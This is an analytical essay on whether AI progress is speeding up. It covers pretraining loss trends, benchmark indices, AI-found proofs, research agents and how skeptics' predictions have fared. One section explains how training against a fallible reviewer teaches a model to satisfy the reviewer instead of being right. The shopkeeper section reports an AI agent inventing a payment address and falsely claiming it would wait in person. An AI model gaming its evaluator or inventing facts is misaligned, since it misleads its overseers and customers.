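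Then loss began to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) plots the losses against release dates, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The second rate is 7.1 times the first, which is the source of the claim that loss is falling seven times faster.

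The ratio is so high partly because the earlier rate was unusually low. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08 within about a year, which is at least half the 2026 pace. Slower progress from 2023 to 2025 then lowered the average for the whole earlier period.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI was simply catching up. It had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and used computing power it previously couldn't exploit. This would explain a sudden drop without AI systems having helped with the research.

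If gw is right, the average rate since GPT-4 is a better guide to the future than the 2026 rate. If OpenAI reached a loss of 0.76 only in November 2026, loss fell by 0.15 in about 3.7 years, or 0.04 a year. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take over three years at the old rate, about 21 months at the average rate, and five to six months at the 2026 rate. Losses from 2027 should show which rate is the better guide, because a catch-up ends once the backlog is used up.

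### What the loss data leave open

OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new version cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the curve may understate progress in the flat years and so inflate the sevenfold ratio.

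The test code also comes from OpenAI's own programmers. A model trained on more code in their style would predict that code better, but it might not predict medical records or novels any better.

Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power in place of dates. Without that version, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether loss fell because the company used far more computing power for training or because it found better methods. The dated chart therefore can't test the scaling law, which relates loss to model size and data, not time.

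Other companies' histories may differ. Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve on 4 December. That curve also falls over time, but the companies use different data and units, so a reader can compare only the shapes of the two curves.

The claim that prediction error is falling more slowly was right about OpenAI from 2023 to late 2025 but, unless the measurement is badly flawed, is wrong about 2026. There is too little data to show whether the new pace will last.

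### Abilities rose while loss stood still

Loss measures only pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Kaplan stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal reports the comparison that Kaplan drew from OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
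| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss also scored differently, at 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its abilities, but no maximum.

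On the public version of the index, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best score among models without reasoning had risen by only 6. Someone who followed only ordinary LLMs in early 2025 would have seen much slower progress.

The best score has since risen above that trend. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, so at 14 points a year the record would have reached about 168 in November. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reports a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

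Epoch AI derives the index's scale statistically from benchmark results, so 14 points near the top may not represent as much added ability as 14 points lower down. The acceleration also depends on what the benchmarks test. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of ability sped up when reasoning models arrived. Progress on the fourth, which used WeirdML, continued along a straight line. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

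Even WeirdML showed steady progress, so the claim that abilities are improving more slowly is wrong for the tasks these benchmarks cover. The index can't show whether abilities that no benchmark captures have kept pace.

### One speed-up per company

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist splits the index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 with reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up only once and then improved at a fairly constant rate. Anthropic took the lead after its speed-up, so a chart of the best model at each point, whichever company made it, can appear to show two successive accelerations.

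This challenges METR's estimate that AI's help with research explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, AI assistants may have contributed less to that acceleration. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra did not see the redacted evidence and nostalgebraist had only public scores, so neither can rule out the other's explanation.

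Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind's internal index of AI abilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and more investment in its organisation. The company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

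That explanation attributes an unusually good result partly to more computing, which fits poorly with the idea that scaling has hit a wall. It fits just as poorly with some forecasters' assumption that AI is already making progress faster everywhere.

In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. His statement and the October analysis can both be true. AI may have begun to help more since that analysis, or its help may have kept progress steady as further gains became harder to find. The report's headline is about faster Gemini releases, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster. For now, the measured trend is better evidence than his remark.

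### Do new training methods vindicate the skeptics?

The success of reinforcement learning supports the claim that larger pretrained models would not be enough. Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI got most of its progress from something other than lower loss. Computing power also explains little of Anthropic's recent progress. According to Faisal, Kaplan's post repeats a disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so these models used at most about five times as much. By the 2022 formula, five times as much computing removes only about a fifth of the loss above the minimum.

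Defenders of scaling can answer that reinforcement learning can be scaled too. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose smoothly with the amount of computing used for reinforcement learning, and with the amount the model used on each answer. Reinforcement learning also builds on pretraining. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model use it.

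Much of this disagreement is about what "scale" means. If it means any productive use of more computing, scale has succeeded over the last few years, and the skeptics' claim has lost much of its support. If it means larger models and more text, the skeptics were right, but their claim matters little for predicting when AGI will arrive, because no leading company now relies on pretraining alone. Forecasts that extend METR's time horizons or Epoch AI's index do not depend on the source of the gains, but they assume that developers will keep finding new sources when old ones run out. Reasoning models are only one recent example of such a source.

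The claim that scale alone will not produce AGI therefore remains plausible, and nothing from 2026 refutes it. But a skeptic who uses it to predict a late date must also argue that the missing ideas will take a long time to find. Reasoning models arrived eighteen months after GPT-4. Sutskever, who thinks something more important than reasoning models is still missing, told Patel in 2025 that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, or roughly 2030 to 2045.

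## Does success on checkable problems carry over to open-ended work?

Most of the gains since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answers. One such field is mathematics, where AI systems had proved several of the most famous conjectures by late 2026. Many skeptics now base their case on work that no program can check, such as running a business, designing a study or finding out what a customer needs.

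### What a cheap check makes possible

A checkable problem is one whose answers a program can verify quickly and reliably. Formal proofs are the purest example. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that Lean requires even the trivial steps a human author would skip, so translating a proof into Lean is slow work for people. Claude did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, although mathematicians had expected it to take years.

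A checker is as useful after training as during it, because it lets people discard failed attempts. If a model solves a hard problem in only 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer in 500 independent attempts is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%, and the checker will find it. Without a checker, someone would have to pick out the correct answers, about five of the 500.

Open-ended work needs a human reviewer, or another AI model in that role, and reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a share $p$ of attempts are right, and the reviewer accepts all of those but also a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

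$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

The table uses a reviewer who misses one wrong answer in twenty.

| Attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right, with this reviewer | With a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 100% |
| 10% | 69% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% | 100% |

If a developer used this reviewer to train the 1% model, about five of every six rewarded attempts would be wrong, and the model would mainly learn to satisfy the reviewer. The problem shrinks as models improve, since the same reviewer is good enough for a model that is right half the time. But training also pushes a model towards mistakes its reviewer misses, which raises $f$.

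### Narayanan and Kapoor: AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case that high test scores will not quickly transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, whose enormous effects took decades to arrive.

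*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of a method from the products companies build with it and from the spread of those products. Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example from programming. The LLM is the invention, an AI code editor is a product, and people using it to make simple apps are early adopters. A benchmark tests the model, so it provides little evidence about whether the product is useful. Passing a bar exam, for instance, does not show that a model can interview a frightened client or decide which argument to drop.

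One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in an independent study at a Michigan hospital, it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis while issuing alerts for 18% of all patients. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which often means the doctor already suspects an infection.

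Reliability is a separate problem from average ability. An agent that handles 50 customer requests a day with 99% accuracy makes a mistake about every other day. If the mistakes all concern refunds, the company can have a person handle refunds and leave the rest to the agent. If they can occur anywhere, someone has to check everything, and much of the saving disappears.

Even a reliable product spreads slowly if people have to reorganise their work around it. Factories gained little from electric motors until they replaced the central steam engine with a motor on each machine and rearranged the floor, which took about forty years. *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) discusses a current example from Narayanan and Kapoor: AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

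This argument can hold even if models are strong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned that readers who were drawn to their view by GPT-5's disappointing release might have misunderstood it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast. They also take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change, and they see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

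Slow institutions are a good reason to expect slow economic change, but a poor reason to expect AGI to arrive late. A model could match people on most cognitive tasks while hospitals were still deciding whether to buy it. Even the economic definition of AGI requires only that a system *can* automate most valuable work, not that employers have let it. AI companies also don't need a regulator's permission to use their own models for research, so institutional delay is weakest where it would most affect when AGI arrives. The points about benchmarks and reliability are relevant to AGI dates because they cast doubt on whether the models can do the work at all.

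### A proof about permanents

Some skeptics make the stronger claim that models only recombine what they have seen. The mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence against this claim, and the proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture is among the easier ones to explain.

To compute the permanent of a square table of numbers, called a matrix, you choose one number from each row so that no two are in the same column, and multiply them together. You do this for every possible choice and add up the products. The determinant uses the same products but gives half of them a minus sign. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) calculates that the matrix with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9 has determinant 0 and permanent 450.

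A matrix with 20 rows has 2.4 quintillion such products, but a computer can find its determinant in a few thousand steps. The shortcut is to subtract multiples of one row from another until most of the entries are zero, which leaves the determinant unchanged. It fails for the permanent:

| Matrix (rows separated by a slash) | Determinant | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 / 3 4 | −2 | 10 |
| 1 2 / 0 −2, after subtracting three times the first row from the second | −2 | −2 |

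In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that computing the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix with only addition and multiplication takes a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of $n$. VP is roughly the class of formulas that such calculations can evaluate efficiently. VNP, which contains the permanent, appears to be a larger class, and the question was whether it really is.

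On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that it is. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, the proof shows that the permanent needs at least

$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}} = n^{c(\log n)^{1/3}}$$

operations for large $n$, where $c$ is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. The power of $n$ keeps growing, although very slowly. With $c$ = 1 it would be 2 for a matrix with 256 rows and 3 for one with 134 million. OpenAI released its own proof, with a slightly weaker bound, about four hours later. The best known method takes around $2^n$ operations, so the true cost may be far higher than either bound.

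For decades, the best-known plan for separating the permanent from the determinant relied on advanced geometry and the theory of symmetry. Surprisingly, Anthropic's proof uses almost none of that geometry. It splits the problem into two cases and settles one of them by diagonalization, a 19th-century method. Diagonalization can show, for example, that a list of infinite sequences is incomplete by building a new sequence that differs from the first on the list in its first place, from the second in its second place, and so on. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes both companies' proofs as a highly nontrivial compression step followed by diagonalization. He thinks the diagonalization lets them avoid a known barrier that rules out many other approaches.

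Tom Gur of Cambridge University said the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). The advance does not settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, because ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply.

People contributed little to the proof itself. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean code, while Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. But people had already posed the question, defined the classes VP and VNP, and shown that the permanent was the right polynomial to study.

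### The Riemann hypothesis and the role of experts

People did much more for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and states that all the points where this function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

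In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the techniques Claude used to lead to a full proof.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a full proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, according to a Quanta Magazine article that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. By contrast, most of the results OpenAI released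 in October came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of what the model could have done alone.

Progress has been slower on explaining the proof so that people can understand it. This task is open-ended, since Lean can confirm that a rewritten proof is still correct but no program can check whether a reader will see why it works. Five days after the release, a team at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of only 76,000 lines. But Rubinstein's readable account, written with the help of three AI systems, is still unfinished, and he calls it a work in progress in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms and proves none of them outright.

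### Recombination and new ideas

Both proofs combine known ideas, as a skeptic could point out. Diagonalization is old, and the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to a number theorist Torres cites. But most proofs by human mathematicians also combine known ideas. If recombination includes finding an argument that experts had missed for 47 years, the claim is true of these models but doesn't establish any limit on what they can do. The proofs refute the claim if recombination means staying close to examples in the training data.

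Another result is even harder to explain as repetition, because it contradicts an assumption that researchers considered probably true. For many years they had used the exponential time hypothesis, which assumes a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain logic puzzle, to derive limits for many other problems. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an AI-generated algorithm, released by OpenAI in October 2026, that beats the assumed limit.

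However, all these problems came with an exact statement and a way to recognise success. Choosing a worthwhile question is a different skill, which ARC Prize hopes to approach with ARC-AGI-4. The models also failed on most of the problems they attempted. OpenAI's October release settled about 370 open problems, but Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that this was under 10% of the problems given to the AI. Mathematicians can tolerate this failure rate because Lean separates the successes from the failures, but an employer could not tolerate an accountant who got only one set of books in ten right.

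### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real work assigned by its researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated completion rate was 46% in October, compared with 23% in March.

A success rate below one half can still save time. Suppose a task takes a person $t$ hours and checking the agent's work takes $c$ hours. If the check catches every failure, and the person then does the task from scratch, handing it over saves time whenever

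$$c + (1-p)\,t < t, \quad\text{or}\quad c < p\,t$$

If an AI succeeds at a three-hour task 46% of the time, using it saves time only if checking its work takes less than 83 minutes. At the March success rate, the limit was 41 minutes. An automatic test easily meets either limit, but judging the design of an experiment may take as long as designing it.

The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the cost for the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day.

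Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A simple division between checkable and open-ended work doesn't explain this gap, because programmers can run serving code and measure its speed, whereas deciding whether a training run looks healthy takes some judgment. Serving code has to work with a large existing system and particular hardware, so many of its requirements may not appear in the instructions. The amount of unwritten local knowledge a task requires may matter as much as whether a program can check the result.

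### Software developers with and without AI

METR's 2025 trial with software developers showed that people can misjudge how useful AI is. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and reading and rejecting the others took time.

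That trial used AI tools from early 2025, which are now long out of date. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, although both estimates were also compatible with a small slowdown. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those were likely the tasks where AI helped most.

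Another METR study asked maintainers of software projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also reject some good human work. A change can pass every test and still be hard to read, break something the tests don't cover, or ignore the project's conventions. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share rejected may well be lower now. Still, programming is one of the most checkable kinds of work, and even there a benchmark score overstated how much of the output people could use.

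In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues stress the importance of independently evaluating claims about large demonstrations.

### An AI shopkeeper

Running a business takes many small decisions, and the result is easy to measure but slow to arrive. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* recounts some of what went wrong. The model sometimes gave customers an invented payment address. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it started selling metal objects at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. It also told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie.

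A second phase went much better. By December 2025 Anthropic had given the shopkeeper newer models, better software for tracking stock and customers, and a second AI agent as its manager. Weeks with a loss had become rare. But the agents were still easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

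Some of the improvement came from ordinary procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that useful AI depends on the product as well as the model. It also shows that developers can add the missing parts of a product within months when they control the business and it is small. But the shop isn't typical of businesses, because its customers were mostly the developers' colleagues, who tried to trick it for fun. Profit over a few months also doesn't show whether an agent could keep a company going through a bad year.

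### Is the gap closing?

Results on open-ended work have improved. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate, the developers' slowdown probably became a speed-up, and the shop stopped losing money in most weeks. But results on checkable problems improved too, so the gap between the two may not have narrowed.

OpenAI's percentages allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. If success falls with task length along METR's curve with $\beta$ = 1, and the typical task in OpenAI's group takes three hours, then the 23% success rate in March implies a 50% horizon of 0.9 hours, and the 46% rate in October implies 2.6 hours. The horizon would then have doubled about every 4.6 months, compared with 3.6 months on METR's tasks, where the best horizon is about 40 hours. With a doubling every 4.6 months, agents would reach a 40-hour horizon on OpenAI's everyday research tasks in about 18 months,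 or spring 2028.

The estimate is fragile because it rests on two percentages, and the tasks may have changed as researchers learned which ones to hand over. Naam used only OpenAI's figures from June to October, with a stricter success rate, and found much slower growth. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would move to late 2029. Either way, the gap looks more like a few years' delay than a permanent limit, at least for this kind of research work.

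An AI also needn't master all open-ended work to hasten AGI. Much of AI research involves improving a measurable quantity, such as a model's loss or training speed. The rest includes deciding what to measure, and there the evidence still favours the skeptics. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, and Kinniment and colleagues found none of them useful.

### How to measure transfer

A better test would use pairs of tasks from the same field that take people equally long. A program would score one task in each pair. Experts would judge the other without knowing whether a person or an AI had done it. Researchers could then follow successive models and calculate

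$$T = \frac{\text{doublings of the time horizon on open-ended tasks}}{\text{doublings on checkable tasks}}$$

A value near 1 would mean that open-ended ability keeps pace with ability on checkable problems, and a value near 0 would mean that progress on checkable problems is almost no guide to performance on other work. The rough figures above give about 0.8, but OpenAI's tasks mix the two kinds. To show that skill carries over, rather than improving separately on each kind of task, developers would also have to keep the open-ended tasks out of training, or at least disclose what they trained on.

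A single value of $T$ would still hide large differences between fields. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a model's uneven abilities as a profile, which would suit this purpose better than an average.

Testing AI on whole jobs requires longer trials that measure results instead of activity. OpenAI's report counts experiments and changed lines of code, and both can rise without any improvement in the research. A company could give agents to randomly chosen teams and, six months later, compare the teams on what customers buy or keep using and on the cost of errors. METR's follow-up suggests that many people would refuse to be in the group without AI. Giving that group last year's model would avoid this problem and would show how much each benchmark gain adds to real work, which is what matters for timelines.

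## How dated predictions by skeptics and forecasters have fared

Skeptics and forecasters have both made predictions with deadlines, and some of those deadlines have passed. A fair count has to include both hits and misses and score each prediction as it was originally stated.

Many predictions are too vague to score as right or wrong. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus wrote that AI agents would be "far from reliable" that year, except perhaps in very narrow uses. He didn't say what failure rate would count as unreliable, so an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten could be evidence for or against his prediction. A forecast that AGI "may" arrive by 2027 is just as hard to score, because "may" could mean a 5% chance or a 60% one.

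### The Brier score

For predictions with a clear test and a stated probability, the Brier score measures how far the probabilities were from what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose Ana and Ben predict the same ten events, and seven of them happen.

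| | Probability given to each event | Score for an event that happens | Score for one that doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| Ben | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

Both expected all ten events to happen, and seven did. But Ana's three confident misses give her a worse score than she would have got by answering 50% every time.

Grading a forecast as a simple "hit" can be misleading. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) credits the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with a hit because an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more, and Paul Christiano, who took the other side of a bet with him, had put it at 8%. At those figures, Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85. Yudkowsky's is better because it is lower,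 but both had thought the event unlikely.

### Marcus's yearly lists

Marcus sorted his 25 predictions for 2025 by confidence, which most commentators don't do. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct. If "high confidence" means 90%, his Brier score on those 17 is about 0.06.

Marcus's score is excellent, but most of the predictions were easy. He predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue, that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and that models would still make things up. Someone who expected AGI in 2028 could have agreed with nearly all of this. Marcus also graded the list himself, and several items had no stated test for whether they had come true.

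Marcus had counted all seven of his main predictions for 2024 as right too, with a possible asterisk for OpenAI's o3. One of them was that the year would bring no massive advance. OpenAI announced o3 that December but did not release it until 2025, so whether this prediction was right depends on whether an announcement counts and whether reasoning models were a massive advance. The prediction looks wrong given what reasoning models led to.

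Marcus's financial predictions did worse. He admitted he was "flat out wrong about investors", who kept funding OpenAI at rising valuations. He then thought valuations might start to fall in 2025. For 2026, he predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, but added that valuations might rise before they fell, which makes the claim very hard to refute. In November, he conceded in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected, but pointed out that Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months. He was wrong about the timing, though he may still be right that valuations will fall.

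### The offer to Elon Musk

In 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him a $100,000 bet against it. Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
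- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and others joined in, and *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) repeated the offer at the higher stake. Musk did not accept, so the offer is only a dated prediction. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three. He called this a clarification, and it fits the word "general", but it makes the test harder.

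### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus found someone to bet against in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their bet, set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024, covers ten tasks. Marcus will donate $2,000 to charity and Brundage $20,000, whatever the outcome. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage decides where all $22,000 goes. Otherwise, Marcus decides.

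At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks success is at least 91% likely (20/22). Marcus should expect to profit at any lower probability, so he could accept the bet even if he thought AGI by 2027 was more likely than not. If Marcus wins, Brundage was probably overconfident, but AGI could still be near. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

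A panel of judges will decide whether the tasks are feasible at modest cost. The bet's suggested standard for modest cost is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task. Ten completely separate systems would not count, though some tailoring is allowed. The judges can also credit AI with a task that nobody has attempted. Marcus was therefore applying a stricter test than the bet does when he wrote in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten.

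### The ten tasks in December 2026

The evidence is strongest for **formalizing proofs**. Claude has translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. An amendment to the bet requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and limits the background results each paper may depend on. Nobody appears to have run that test, but AI can very probably pass it or come close.

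**Learning a new video game.** With an adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 99% on ARC-AGI-3's games. Those games are small and turn-based, while the bet covers "almost any new video game", which would include fast three-dimensional ones. Astra has done part of the task. Marcus said no AI had done any, in a post that also quoted Astra's score.

**Writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code.** Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on easily checked programming tasks that take people years. It expected AI to reach 90% reliability only on tasks that take people hours or days. The bet requires AI to write the code "reliably", so AI probably fails for now.

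**Making a Nobel-calibre discovery with little human help.** The best candidate is Claude's largely unaided proof of VP ≠ VNP. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and the judges would have to decide whether the proof is a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery, but Brundage has a reasonable case.

The bet requires a model to follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers. Leading models can process images and speech, but no published trial seems to cover the whole task. Patel's complaint that GPT-6 can't edit his videos is a reason to doubt that they can do it, although editing is harder than following a plot.

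**Understanding a new novel.** A 100,000-word novel fits easily into a current model's context. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would manage a similar task before 2030. Current models can probably understand a new novel already, but showing this would require new books, and questions written by people who had read them.

The difficulty in writing obituaries to the standard of *The New York Times* is avoiding invented facts. A second model can check each statement against its source, which should remove most of the inventions. Human readers must judge whether the result is engaging.

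**Writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases.** Software can check every citation against a legal database, so invented cases are easy to detect. To judge persuasiveness, experienced lawyers would need to compare the arguments with human ones without knowing which were which.

Writing Pulitzer-calibre books and writing Oscar-calibre screenplays are separate tasks. There is no good evidence that AI can do either, and very few people can.

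By this count, AI can very probably do one of the ten tasks, and judges might already credit it with several more. Marcus's September statement is therefore out of date, at least for proofs. He still looks more likely to win, because if AI fails at both books and screenplays, Brundage needs it to succeed at all eight of the others.

His offer to Musk looks much weaker. Four of its five tasks also appear in the Brundage bet, but under the Musk offer AI has to do only three tasks and has two more years to do them. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would do at least three before 2030.

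### LeCun's table and his dates

In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves with it. He believed no text explains this, and that a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it became. He set no deadline, but a single counterexample would refute the prediction, and within about a year OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a text model, was answering such questions correctly.

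LeCun's defenders can say that giving the right answer isn't the same as understanding, but that changes the claim, because he had said that the model would not learn the fact. They can also say that models could have learned his example from text written about it. This doesn't help much, since models also answer correctly about a cup on a tray or a dog in a cart. His broader point about physical skill has held up better, given the robots that can't load a dishwasher.

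His dates are harder to score. In 2024 he said once that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more, and another time that it would take several years, if not a decade. AGI in 2030 would refute the first statement and fit the second. AI Forecast Ledger lists his view as pending.

### Laboratory leaders

Leaders of AI companies have often predicted advances in AI too early. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Marcus offered to bet against this prediction, which turned out to be wrong.

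Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Newport found in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that nothing outside programming matched the success of coding agents. In one case, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu.

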